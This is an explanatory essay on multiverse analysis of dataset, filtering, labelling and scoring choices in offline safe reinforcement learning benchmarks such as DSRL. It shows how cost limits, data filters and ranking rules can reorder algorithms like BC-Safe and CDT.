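# Multiverse analysis of dataset choices in safe learning benchmarks

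## What safe learning benchmarks rank and what a multiverse analysis is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts safety violations such as driving off the road. A safe learning benchmark ranks algorithms by how much reward they earn while keeping their cost under a limit. Every such ranking involves choices about the data, the limit and the scoring that could reasonably have been different. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst runs the study under every defensible combination of these choices and reports all the results to show how much the choices matter.

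*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports average scores for a group of robot tasks. Under the usual ranking rule, an algorithm that only imitates safe recordings comes first on these scores, because a rival with far more reward exceeds the cost limit by about one per cent. If the rule allowed a two per cent tolerance on the limit, the rival would come first.

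### The constrained decision problem

Their benchmark, DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), consists of 38 tasks with recorded data. In each task an algorithm has to produce a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state. One run of a task from start to finish is an episode, and the record of an episode is a trajectory:

$$\tau = \big\{(s_t, a_t, r_t, c_t)\big\}_{t=1}^{T}$$

Each of the $T$ steps has a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a cost $c$. The rewards of the episode add up to $R(\tau)$ and the costs to $C(\tau)$. If $J_R(\pi)$ and $J_C(\pi)$ are the averages of these two totals over the episodes of a policy $\pi$, the task is to find the policy that solves

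$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{with} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \kappa,$$

that is, to earn as much reward as possible on average while the average cost per episode stays at or below the cost limit $\kappa$.

In two families of robot tasks, the policy with the highest reward breaks the safety constraint. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs cost when it crosses a boundary or exceeds a set speed. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for running around a circle, but the safe region is narrower than the circle.

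The limit applies to the average cost per episode. A policy with nineteen zero-cost episodes and one with a cost of 400 averages 20, so it passes a limit of 20, just like a policy that has a cost of 20 in every episode. Whether this is the right notion of safety depends on the application, but it is built into the formula before anyone collects data.

In most research on safe reinforcement learning, the algorithm can try actions and observe the results. In offline safe reinforcement learning, it must learn only from a fixed set of trajectories produced by unknown policies. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains why this restriction causes more trouble for cost estimates than for reward estimates. If an algorithm overestimates the reward of every policy by the same amount, it still chooses the same policy as best.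 But the cost estimate is compared with a fixed limit, so a slight underestimate yields an unsafe policy and a slight overestimate yields an overly cautious one. In the DSRL results, the algorithms that rely on such cost estimates show both faults, with costs several times the limit on some tasks and far below it on others.

### Normalised scores and the ranking rule

Rewards on different tasks have different scales, so benchmarks rescale them. DSRL computes

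$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C_\pi}{\kappa},$$

where $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the average reward and cost of the policy in test episodes, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards on record for the task. A normalised cost of 1 is exactly at the limit. (The published reward formula has a factor of 100, which the DSRL results tables leave out, and the published cost formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero when $\kappa = 0$.)

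Suppose that recorded rewards on some task run from 100 to 600, and that three policies are in competition. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Normalised reward | Normalised cost, κ = 15 | Normalised cost, κ = 20 | Normalised cost, κ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 300 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Moderate | 400 | 18 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Fast | 500 | 24 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.96 |

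In the Constrained Decision Transformer paper, Liu and colleagues rank policies with a rule from earlier work on safe exploration. Any safe policy ranks above any unsafe one, with safe policies ordered by higher reward and unsafe policies by lower cost. In the example, the cautious policy ranks first at a limit of 15, the moderate one at 20 and the fast one at 25, even though each policy behaves the same way at all three limits.

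The ranking rule changes abruptly at a normalised cost of 1. A policy with a cost of 0.99 and almost no reward outranks one with a cost of 1.01 and excellent reward, while lowering the cost further below the limit does not improve a policy's rank. One can defend this on the grounds that a safety limit should be strict. But the test scores are averages over a modest number of episodes and training runs, and the rule treats a difference of one hundredth as if it were certain.

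Normalising the scores also involves choices. The Constrained Decision Transformer paper takes $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ from the dataset in use. The DSRL paper fixes them for each task, because the benchmark lets users remove trajectories and each removal would otherwise shift the scale. This difference cannot change the order of two policies within a single task, since both scores are rescaled in the same way, but it can change their order in an average over many tasks, because it changes each task's weight.

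### The seven baseline algorithms

DSRL includes results for seven algorithms. Two of them use behaviour cloning (BC), which learns to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. BC-All trains on every trajectory in the dataset, while BC-Safe trains only on trajectories that satisfy the cost limit. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses an earlier BC-Safe to check whether more elaborate methods do anything beyond copying the data. That version trains on data from a safe policy, whereas DSRL selects safe trajectories individually. The resulting data can differ because a policy that is safe on average can still produce some trajectories above the limit.

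The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is a sequence model, like those underlying language models. It predicts the next action from recent states and actions and two targets, the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed. *CORMA* (2026), which presents a newer method for the same problem, describes how these targets are updated at test time. The user sets the first cost target to $\kappa$, and after each step the program subtracts the reward and cost just received from the targets. For example, targets of 80 and 10 become 78 and 9 after a step with reward 2 and cost 1. A user can therefore change the cost limit without retraining the model.

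BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ are Q-learning methods, which estimate the total reward or cost that will follow from an action. BCQ-Lag builds on BCQ, an offline method that chooses actions similar to those in the data. It adds a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight on cost that rises while the estimated cost is over the limit. BEAR-Lag adds the same cost multiplier to BEAR, which already uses another multiplier to keep the policy close to the data. CPQ (Constraints Penalized Q-learning) assigns high cost to actions unlike those in the data, so the policy avoids them.

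COptiDICE estimates how often the best policy within the limit would visit each recorded state and action, and weights each record by that estimate in training.

These algorithms differ in whether and when they use the cost limit $\kappa$, which matters when varying it. BC-All never uses it, BC-Safe uses it to select training data, CDT takes it as an input at test time, and the other four train to satisfy it.

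### Researcher degrees of freedom and forking paths

The worry that a result may depend on unstated choices took its present form in psychology. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop collecting, which observations to drop, which conditions to compare and which variables to control for. To show that these decisions can produce a false finding, Simmons and colleagues asked 20 students to listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. Going by their dates of birth, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard the instrumental. The difference was statistically significant (p = .040) and the statistics were legitimate, but the researchers had left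 out the other things they had tried.

They then simulated the practice on random data with no effect. A test at the usual 5 per cent level should give a false positive in 5 per cent of such samples. The rate was 9.5 per cent when a researcher could choose between two outcome measures and their average, 7.7 per cent when they could add ten more observations per group, 11.7 per cent when they could control for gender, and 12.6 per cent when they could drop one of three conditions. A researcher with all four options would find a significant result in 61 per cent of samples.

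Researchers can do all of this in good faith. Simmons and colleagues looked through about 30 articles and found that researchers who discarded reaction times for being "too fast" had used cutoffs of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among others. None of these cutoffs is wrong, so each is easy to justify after the fact.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the problem arises even when a researcher runs a single analysis. They write the analysis as $T(y;\phi(y))$, where $y$ is the data and $\phi$ stands for all the decisions about coding, exclusion and comparison. The researcher computes only one test, but $\phi$ depends on $y$ because other data would have suggested different, equally reasonable decisions. In their hypothetical example, a researcher studies whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions concern health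 care or the military. A pattern among men only would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, and so would a pattern among women only, since women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher could therefore report either pattern as support for the theory after running only one test.

A benchmark builder can be in the same position. Suppose the builder plots the collected trajectories by reward and cost, then sets a labelling cutoff (the value at which a trajectory counts as safe in the dataset) where it seems natural on the plot. That is one sensible choice, but a different scatter would have led to a different cutoff. The 61 per cent figure does not apply here, because a ranking is not a significance test, but the reader still sees one result and cannot tell how many others were available.

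### The multiverse analysis of Steegen and colleagues

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the data, keeps the data from influencing their choices but doesn't make those choices less arbitrary. Steegen et al. (2016) made this point in *Increasing Transparency*, which proposed the multiverse analysis. Their premise is that researchers partly construct a dataset by coding, combining and excluding data, so the same raw observations can produce many datasets. They suggested analysing all of them.

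Their example was a pair of studies by Durante and colleagues, which Gelman and Loken had also criticised. Those studies reported that around ovulation single women became less religious and women in relationships more so. Steegen et al. found five processing decisions with more than one reasonable option, and took the alternatives where possible from other papers by the same research group:

- which days of the cycle count as high or low fertility (five options);
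- how to estimate the start of the next period (two options in the first study, three in the second);
- who counts as single (three options);
- whether to exclude women by length of cycle, and by which measure of it (three options);
- whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two options).

The first study has 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty are inconsistent, for instance because they exclude women based on one measure of cycle length but use the other to date the next period. Each of the remaining 120 is now commonly called a universe. The second study has 210 universes.

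The published p-value for religiosity in the first study was .012. Of the 120 universes, 7 gave a p-value below .05, and the rest were spread between there and 1. In the second study, the effect on religiosity was significant in 88 of 210 universes. For the political outcomes in that study, the share of significant universes ranged from 8 per cent for fiscal attitudes to 57 per cent for which candidate the women would donate to. Durante and colleagues had reported no effect on fiscal attitudes.

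Steegen et al. also laid out the p-values in a grid, with one cell per universe, which showed that much of the variation depended on the definition of "single". The questionnaire had offered the answer "dating or involved with only one partner", which fits both groups. The effect on social attitudes was significant in nearly every universe that counted women who gave this answer as single, and in none that counted them as being in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed the choice and cut the first study from 120 universes to 40. A multiverse analysis is often most useful for showing what to measure or define better next time.

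The figure of 7 in 120 does not mean the effect has a 6 per cent chance of being real, because the universes share most of their data, several of the fertility windows overlap, and another team would have listed other options. Steegen et al. accept that the list is subjective and set no threshold for calling a result robust. They argue that a single universe is just as subjective and less informative. They also restrict the list to reasonable options, because when one option is clearly right, variation across the others is uninformative.

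That condition matters because the number of universes grows quickly. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2022) gives the example of five decisions with four options each, which produce 1,024 universes. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a recent guide to the method, describes the typical choice as methodologically defensible but rarely grounded in strong theory, and a multiverse analysis varies choices of this kind.

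### The specification curve

A grid of several hundred cells is hard to read. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposes a plot that shows both the size of each result and the choices behind it. It has two panels on a shared horizontal axis. The upper panel shows each universe's result as a dot, ordered from smallest to largest. The lower panel has a row for every option of every decision, and the marks below each dot show which options produced that result. If the marks in a row cluster at one end, that option tends to produce smaller or larger results, depending on the end.

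Simonsohn and colleagues' main example was a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. Critics had published four letters, each with a different analysis under which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues counted 1,728 reasonable analyses, whose estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more for a feminine name. Most showed more deaths, as the original paper predicted, but only 37 were statistically significant. They point out that the journal could therefore have published nearly 1,700 letters against the claim or 37 supporting it.

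They count an analysis as "reasonable" only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid, and does not duplicate another in the set. For example, adding 1 to a variable before taking its logarithm is too similar to adding 1.1 for the two to count as separate universes. They also propose significance tests for the curve as a whole. According to *Specification Curve Analysis*, an entry in FORRT's open-science glossary, those tests and the form of the plot distinguish the specification curve from the multiverse of Steegen et al. The underlying idea is the same, and a multiverse analysis can display its results as a specification curve.

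For a safe learning benchmark, the upper panel could show either the reward of CDT minus that of BC-Safe or the rank of one algorithm. The lower panel could show the filters, cost limits and ranking rules. If the upper panel shows the reward difference and both algorithms are safe, a rank reversal (a pair of algorithms whose order differs between two universes) appears where the curve crosses zero.

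Machine learning already has an example of this sort. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, introduced the idea using a decision tree in which every path of choices ends in a leaf with its own results. A finding that holds on only some leaves is not robust, and preregistration only fixes the leaf in advance. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, applied the idea to a dispute over two optimisers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's weights in training. They trained an image classifier many times with each optimiser, varying the learning rate (the size of the adjustments) and a minor setting called epsilon, and recorded the difference in test accuracy. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum was more accurate across a broad middle band of learning rates, and Adam was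 more accurate below that band. Learning rate accounted for almost all of the variation and epsilon for almost none, although two earlier replications had pointed to epsilon. A paper that reported only one learning rate could therefore have found either optimiser to be better.

### Choices about data, scoring and the question

The choices behind a safe learning ranking change different things, and an analyst who confuses them can draw the wrong conclusion even from a correctly executed multiverse analysis.

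Some choices change the training data. They include filters (rules that remove, thin or alter trajectories before training), labelling cutoffs, and the data mixture (the shares of safe, unsafe, high-reward and low-reward trajectories). Each new option requires retraining the algorithms, and the result can differ because the algorithms have learned something different.

Other choices change only the scoring: the ranking rule, the tolerance at the limit, the reward scale, or the way scores from many tasks are combined. The policies stay the same, so anyone with the rewards and costs recorded in testing can recompute the ranking in seconds. The tolerance in the opening case is one such choice.

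The cost limit falls partly under both headings. For a trained policy, changing $\kappa$ only changes the pass mark, as in the table of invented policies above. But if the policies are retrained, raising the limit from 20 to 40 also gives BC-Safe more trajectories to imitate, changes CDT's target, and changes the limit BCQ-Lag trains against. Rescoring old policies at the new limit and retraining for it are therefore different experiments and can produce different rankings.

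The remaining choices change the question. Replacing the limit on average cost with a limit on the worst episode tests a different claim. A filter may do the same. DSRL includes one that relabels some dangerous trajectories as low-cost and high-reward, to see how algorithms cope with corrupted records. If an algorithm falls in the ranking under that filter, it is sensitive to corruption, but that does not make its rank on clean data fragile. Liu and colleagues go further in the paper on the Constrained Decision Transformer and treat every pair of a dataset and a cost limit as a separate problem, even when the datasets come from the same simulator. On a strict reading of that view, hardly any change of data would count as an alternative version of the same study, and the multiverse would shrink to the scoring rules.

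That reading seems too strict for how rankings are used. A reader who sees that CDT leads a benchmark usually takes the result to be about CDT, not about one thinning rule and one limit. Which universes belong together depends on what the ranking is meant to describe, and the list of tasks shows how much can depend on this. DSRL takes eight robot tasks from the simulator suite BulletSafetyGym. Over all eight, CDT's normalised cost averages 1.04, and BC-Safe leads because it is the only algorithm under the limit. Five of the eight had already served as the test tasks in the paper that introduced CDT. Over those five, the same DSRL results give CDT an average cost of 0.86, and CDT leads. If the ranking is meant to describe robots in this simulator generally, both lists are samples from the same population and the reversal counts against the ranking. If it is meant to describe cars, drones and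 ants on particular courses, the two lists measure different things, so the change of leader doesn't need explaining.

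## How a safe learning dataset is built and where the choices lie

DSRL's builders made many decisions about its data before anyone could choose between five robot tasks and eight. They chose which policies would produce the trajectories, how randomly those policies would act, and which trajectories to keep. Other researchers have since relabelled the same trajectories to study different problems, which added further choices. A multiverse analysis could vary any of these choices, though some would require new simulator runs while others would only require changing a number in a script.

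### Training the experts

The project behind DSRL has three software packages. FSRL trains the policies that generate the data, DSRL stores the data and the filters, and OSRL implements the algorithms that the benchmark compares. For the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues first trained expert policies with FSRL. These experts learned by acting in the simulator, unlike the algorithms in OSRL.

The experts came from seven training algorithms. Four of them (versions of PPO, TRPO, DDPG and SAC) use a Lagrange multiplier, while CPO, FOCOPS and CVPO enforce the limit in other ways. The paper leaves the training settings to the code and does not break down the trajectories by algorithm. Data from the Lagrangian experts might suit learners that also use a multiplier, such as BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag. An analyst could test this by collecting data only from the three non-Lagrangian algorithms.

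Liu and colleagues gradually raised or lowered the cost limit while training the experts and recorded trajectories along the way, so a single run could produce both cautious and reckless behaviour. Their paper does not include the starting limits, the final limits or the speed of change. One alternative is to train a separate policy for each limit and record only the finished policies. The trajectories would then probably cluster around a few cost levels, with fewer examples of half-trained behaviour.

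Most of these experts draw each action from a bell curve around a preferred action, and the curve tends to narrow as training proceeds. Liu and colleagues report that they kept its standard deviation from falling below $e^{-2}$, about 0.14, because an expert that stops exploring early cannot adapt when the limit changes. The data therefore show a deliberately noisy version of each expert. A lower minimum would make the recorded actions more consistent, which should matter most for behaviour cloning.

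The trajectories for the nine driving tasks, which run in the MetaDrive simulator, come instead from the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of rules for following other cars. The model's parameters were varied to make the driver more or less aggressive, but the paper doesn't give their values. If an algorithm does well on the robot tasks and badly on the driving tasks, the reason may be the source of the data rather than the kind of task.

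### Merging and thinning the runs

Liu and colleagues applied a density filter during collection, to save memory, and again after collection, once they had merged the runs for each task. The filter treats each trajectory as a point on a plane, with total cost on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical axis, and removes some of the points in crowded regions as redundant. Liu and colleagues do not state in the paper how large a region is or how many trajectories it may keep.

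These two numbers can greatly change the data mixture. As an invented example, suppose the experts produce 1,000 trajectories. Of these, 800 are safe and fall in one small region, while 200 are unsafe and lie in twenty other regions, ten in each.

| Most trajectories kept per region | Safe | Unsafe | Safe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maximum | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| 40 | 40 | 200 | 17% |

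The safe share of the finished dataset thus depends on both the filter and the experts' behaviour. Thinning makes sense for a benchmark that aims at variety, because an algorithm learns little from hundreds of near-identical trajectories. It is less suitable for one meant to imitate the logs of a working system, where the most common behaviour would dominate.

Users can thin the released data further but cannot restore what the builders removed. They can also collect new data with FSRL, which may take little computing time for simple tasks. Liu and colleagues report that most of their expert algorithms solve one car-circling task in about ten minutes on four processors.

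According to the paper, the release has over 75,000 trajectories. The counts in the paper's overview add up to 75,207, while those in its task-by-task list add up to 76,093. The difference of 886 is the size of the BallCircle dataset, so that task seems to be missing from the overview. The datasets range from 651 trajectories for CarRun to 5,728 for AntCircle, and every driving task has exactly 1,000.

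### The three optional filters

Users can take a DSRL dataset whole or apply one or more of three further filters. The same filter settings always produce the same dataset. Liu and colleagues arrive at "hundreds" of datasets from 38 tasks because users can combine the filters.

The first is also a density filter, but unlike the one used in construction, it tests how algorithms perform with less data by reducing a dataset to a chosen percentage of its trajectories. The paper reports results by percentage but doesn't explain how the filter picks the trajectories to drop. Dropping them at random would preserve the data mixture, whereas thinning the crowded regions again would change it.

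The partial discarding filter removes every trajectory inside a rectangle on the cost-reward plane. The user sets two corners, and the filter drops each trajectory $\tau$ for which

$$r_{\min} \le R(\tau) \le r_{\max} \quad \text{and} \quad c_{\min} \le C(\tau) \le c_{\max}.$$

Here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the edges of the rectangle, not the ends of the reward scale used to normalise scores. Liu and colleagues define two standard versions, "tempting" and "low-reward".

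| | Lower half of cost | Upper half of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half of reward | Removed in the tempting version | Removed in the low-reward version |
| Lower half of reward | Kept in both | Kept in both |

The tempting version leaves out trajectories that combine high reward with low cost, so all its remaining high-reward trajectories have high cost. The low-reward version keeps those trajectories and instead leaves out ones with both high reward and high cost. Its name fits because reward tends to rise with cost in many of the robot tasks, so this removes the highest rewards.

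"Half" in the DSRL paper could mean half of the range of recorded values or half of the trajectories. In the CarGoal1 task, costs run up to 120, so the middle of the range is 60. But more than half of the trajectories have a cost below 40, according to the counts in *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026), which relabels the DSRL data. A trajectory with a cost of 50 is therefore in the lower half of the range but the upper half of the trajectories.

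The outlier filter keeps every trajectory but changes the recorded totals of some high-cost ones (1, 5 or 10 per cent in the experiments). It lowers their total cost to below the cost limit and raises their total reward, but the recorded behaviour stays as dangerous as before. The description doesn't specify how the filter spreads the new totals over the steps of an episode, or whether the percentage is of the high-cost trajectories or of the whole dataset. In BallCircle, 501 of the 886 trajectories have a cost above 40, so 10 per cent could mean 50 trajectories or 89.

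This filter would affect the seven baseline algorithms to different degrees. BC-Safe would treat the altered trajectories as safe and imitate them. BC-All ignores rewards and costs, so its results should stay the same apart from random variation, and an analyst can use it to check that the filter works as intended.

### Relabelling the data for two experts

Seo and colleagues study imitation learning, in which an algorithm learns from demonstrations without rewards or costs. Their algorithm receives one set of safe demonstrations, which may have low rewards, and one set of high-reward demonstrations, which may be unsafe. No public benchmark existed for this problem, so they built one from all 38 DSRL tasks with two labelling cutoffs.

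The cost cutoff is 20, 40 or 80 depending on the task, and these values come from the cost limits in the DSRL paper. Trajectories below the cutoff are "safe", and those above it are "non-preferred". The reward cutoff is the 90th percentile of reward among the safe trajectories. Any trajectory above it is "performant", whatever its cost. The "unlabelled" set is the complete dataset.

For BallCircle, the cutoffs are a cost of 40 and a reward of about 712, which give 385 safe, 338 performant, 501 non-preferred and 886 unlabelled trajectories. These sets overlap. The published shares allow an approximate reconstruction of the data mixture:

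| | Reward above 712 | Reward up to 712 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost below 40 | 39 | 346 | 385 |
| Cost above 40 | 299 | 202 | 501 |
| Total | 338 | 548 | 886 |

The reward cutoff is a percentile of the safe group, so by definition about a tenth of the safe trajectories in every task are performant. Changing the cost cutoff changes the safe group and therefore the reward cutoff. An analyst who wants to vary only the cost cutoff must decide whether to recalculate the reward cutoff or hold it at 712, and the two options produce different datasets.

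The labelled data also depend on chance, because Seo and colleagues draw ten safe trajectories and ten performant ones at random. They train on these and the whole unlabelled set. Only about 39 of the 338 performant trajectories in BallCircle are also safe, so a random draw of ten includes none of them about 29 per cent of the time. The algorithm then has no labelled example that is both performant and safe, unless one is among the ten safe trajectories.

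Labels based on outcomes can also reflect luck. In the Goal, Button and Push tasks, the starting layout is random, and Liu and colleagues point out that a robot may happen to start with a clear path to its goal. It then earns a high reward without violating any safety constraints, whichever policy controls it. In the relabelled data, between 20 and 47 per cent of the performant trajectories in these tasks are also safe, compared with 3 to 9 per cent in the Circle tasks of the same simulator. The tasks differ in other ways too, but some of the gap probably comes from favourable starts. An algorithm that imitates the actions in a lucky trajectory cannot reproduce the layout that made them safe.

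One way around this is to label policies instead of trajectories, as Seo and colleagues did for six tasks in a second set of experiments. They trained a new policy for each combination of safe or unsafe behaviour and high or medium reward, then mixed the policies' trajectories in chosen proportions. This gave them direct control over the data mixture, but they had to train four policies for each task.

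The meaning of "tempting" has also shifted. The tempting filter in DSRL is designed to remove trajectories that are both safe and performant, while *FAWAC* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for datasets in which most trajectories have high reward but are unsafe. By the DexDICE cutoffs, about 60 per cent of the DroneCircle trajectories are performant and unsafe, so the complete dataset already fits the *FAWAC* description, even though it still contains about 73 trajectories of the kind the DSRL filter is designed to remove. Two papers could therefore both report results on tempting data and mean different things.

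### Building sets of behaviour to avoid

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) also uses DSRL, to study learning from bad examples. Its algorithm receives 50 "non-preferred" trajectories and 200 unlabelled ones, again without rewards or costs. Non-preferred trajectories are above 50 per cent in reward and in the top 25 per cent in cost. "Preferred" trajectories meet the same reward condition but are in the bottom 25 per cent in cost. The unlabelled set mixes these two kinds, so neither set includes trajectories with middling costs.

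The paper does not say what proportion of the unlabelled trajectories are preferred, which affects how hard the problem is. In the Walker2d task, preferred trajectories have an average cost of 12 and non-preferred ones an average cost of 325. If half of the 200 unlabelled trajectories were preferred, their average cost would be about 168. If four fifths were preferred, it would be about 75, and an algorithm that copied everything would start from much safer examples.

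The same three researchers use a different dataset in *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026). They argue that real trajectories with high reward rarely divide into a low-cost group and a high-cost group. They therefore keep every trajectory above 50 per cent in reward, whatever its cost, and draw 50 non-preferred ones at random from the top 30 per cent in cost. Their argument is a sound reason for a new dataset, but the change also removes a condition that favoured SafeDICE, a rival method in both papers, which assumes that the unlabelled data contain only low-cost and high-cost behaviour.

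The 50 per cent reward threshold is probably a fraction of the maximum reward or of the reward range. It cannot be the median, because 673 trajectories pass it in the PointCircle2 task, about three quarters of the 895 that DSRL lists. The average costs in both papers suggest that the cost percentages also refer to the range.

On that reading, suppose a trajectory in the PointGoal1 task, where recorded costs run up to 100, has high reward and a cost of 50. Seo and colleagues would label it non-preferred because its cost exceeds their cutoff of 40. The 2025 dataset of Burnwal and colleagues would exclude it. Their 2026 dataset would include it as an unlabelled example that the algorithm may imitate.

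The scoring also changed. In the 2025 paper, a normalised reward of 1 is the reward of a COptiDICE policy trained with the true rewards and costs, whereas in the 2026 paper it is the reward of a CDT policy. Normalised cost in both papers is also measured relative to the reference policy, so 0 means "as safe as the reference" and no fixed value marks the cost limit. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same task.

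The papers may have used different trajectories, because some of the averages they report exceed the maximums reported elsewhere. For Walker2d, the DSRL paper gives a maximum cost of 300, but the non-preferred trajectories have an average cost of 325 in the first paper by Burnwal and colleagues and 616 in the second. In the second paper, these trajectories also have an average reward of about 4,007, which is above the maximum of 3,418 that Seo and colleagues list. Burnwal and colleagues do not explain the figures, but they may have used a different release of the data. A multiverse analysis should therefore record which release it used.

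Yao, Cen and colleagues change the data more radically with OASIS, which uses a diffusion model (a type of generative model) to synthesise offline data closer to the desired safe and rewarding behaviour. The choices then include the generator's settings as well as the selection of real trajectories.

### An inventory of the choices

Defining a universe requires stating the order of the steps as well as the choices, because the order can matter. Suppose an analyst applies the tempting filter to BallCircle and then relabels the data with the DexDICE rule. If "half" means half of the range, the filter removes all 39 trajectories that were both safe and performant. The 90th percentile is then recalculated from the remaining safe trajectories, and a tenth of them are labelled performant although their rewards are mediocre. If the analyst instead fixes the reward cutoff at 712 before filtering,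 no remaining trajectory is both safe and performant. Both orders are easy to program, and a description such as "filtered and relabelled" fits either.

The table lists the choices made in this pipeline and in the scoring. "New data" means the analyst must run policies in the simulator again and then retrain the algorithms being compared.

| Choice | What it changes | What testing an alternative requires |
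|---|---|---|
| Expert algorithms and their settings | The kinds of behaviour in the data | New data |
| Cost limits during expert training | The spread of trajectories over cost levels | New data |
| Floor on randomness | How noisy the recorded actions are | New data |
| Aggressiveness of the rule-based drivers | The range of risk in the driving tasks | New data |
| Density filter in construction | The data mixture and the size of the dataset | Retraining for a stricter filter, new data for a looser one |
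| Release of the dataset | Possibly the trajectories themselves | Retraining |
| Optional density filter | The amount of data, and perhaps the mixture | Retraining |
| Partial discarding filter | Which combinations of reward and cost are available | Retraining |
| Outlier filter | The recorded rewards and costs, but not the behaviour | Retraining |
| Labelling cutoffs | Which trajectories count as safe, performant or non-preferred | Retraining |
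| Composition of the unlabelled set | The share of good examples among those an algorithm may imitate | Retraining |
| Random draw of demonstrations | Which examples carry a label | Retraining |
| Order of filtering and labelling | The cutoffs and the groups they define | Retraining |
| Cost limit | The pass mark, and for most algorithms the training data or target | Rescoring for policies already trained, retraining for the full effect |
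| List of tasks | The weight of each kind of task in the average | Rescoring if results exist for every task |
| Reward scale or reference policy | The weight of each task in the average | Rescoring, plus training for a new reference policy |
| Ranking rule and tolerance at the limit | The order of algorithms with the same scores | Rescoring |

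## What filters and data mixtures do to the results

BC-All and BC-Safe, two of the seven DSRL baselines, use the same learning algorithm, but only BC-Safe filters its training data. On the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, BC-All averages a normalised reward of 0.64 and a normalised cost of 3.36, while BC-Safe averages a reward of 0.52 and a cost of 0.82. The usual ranking rule, applied to these averages, places BC-Safe first of the seven and BC-All sixth.

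Only behaviour cloning has its data filtered this way. The other five baselines train on the complete dataset, so the benchmark does not show whether BC-Safe leads because of its algorithm or its training data. To find out, researchers would have to retrain every algorithm on every version of the data and score them all the same way. Some published experiments come close to this. Others change the data for a single algorithm, which shows how robust that algorithm is but not whether the ranking would change.

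### The DSRL filter experiments

Liu and colleagues retrained their baselines on filtered data and kept the scoring the same, so their experiments can test whether filtering changes how the algorithms rank. They plot results averaged over each simulator's tasks and comment on the trends, but they don't re-rank the algorithms for each filter setting.

In the density experiments, most algorithms had lower costs when they received more of the data. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were very sensitive to the amount of data, while CDT performed well with little. This may be because BCQ-Lag and CPQ have to estimate the future cost of an action, which is hard with few examples, whereas CDT only has to predict the next recorded action. But BEAR-Lag also estimates future costs, and Liu and colleagues do not single it out as sensitive to the amount of data.

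A difference of this kind can reverse the ranking of two algorithms with similar costs. On the full BulletSafetyGym data, CDT's average cost is 1.04 and CPQ's is 1.12. Both are unsafe, and CDT ranks higher because its cost is lower. If more data cut CPQ's cost by 11 per cent and left CDT's unchanged, CPQ would count as safe and overtake CDT, even though its reward is less than half of CDT's (0.33 against 0.68).

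In the outlier experiments, where up to 10 per cent of the high-cost trajectories had false records, performance dropped far more for some algorithms than for others. On the SafetyGymnasium tasks, CPQ's reward fell sharply and its cost rose. The appendix has a corrected version of the main-text plot, so values are better read from there. The comments on CPQ are the same in both places.

The partial discarding filter changed the results as one would expect. On the BulletSafetyGym tasks, the tempting datasets, which lack trajectories with high reward and low cost, usually led to policies with high reward and high cost. The low-reward datasets, which lack trajectories with high reward and high cost, tended to make the policies safer.

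Even a weak effect could change the ranking. BC-Safe leads on the full BulletSafetyGym data only because CDT's cost is 4 per cent over the limit. If the low-reward filter brought CDT's cost within the limit and left its reward above BC-Safe's, CDT would lead. Liu and colleagues suggest reshaping a dataset to adjust a benchmark's difficulty, but doing so may also change which algorithm wins.

### Whole trajectories, segments and single steps

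A filter can keep or drop whole trajectories, short segments or single steps. Haroon and Fleming (2026) compared these options in *Certified Safety Curation* on 15 DSRL tasks: five velocity tasks with a cost limit of 20 and ten navigation tasks with a limit of 25. They trained behaviour cloning on different selections from the same data and counted the tasks on which its average cost stayed within the limit.

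| Training data for behaviour cloning | Safe tasks out of 15 |
|---|---|
| All trajectories | 2 |
| All safe trajectories (BC-Safe) | 12 |
| All safe segments | 2 |
| Random trajectories | 1 |
| Trajectories with the highest reward | 0 |
| Trajectories with the lowest reward | 8 |
| Trajectories with the best learned safety scores | 12 |

The learned scores in the last row come from a neural network trained to predict which of two short clips is safer. These experiments test the filters with only one learning algorithm, so they don't show how different algorithms compare.

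The random and reward-based selections each contain as many trajectories as there are safe ones in the dataset. Random selection still fails, so BC-Safe's safety does not come from training on less data. On Walker2d, using less data raised the cost. Cloning the full dataset gave a cost of 10 in a single training run, while cloning a random subset gave an average of 73.

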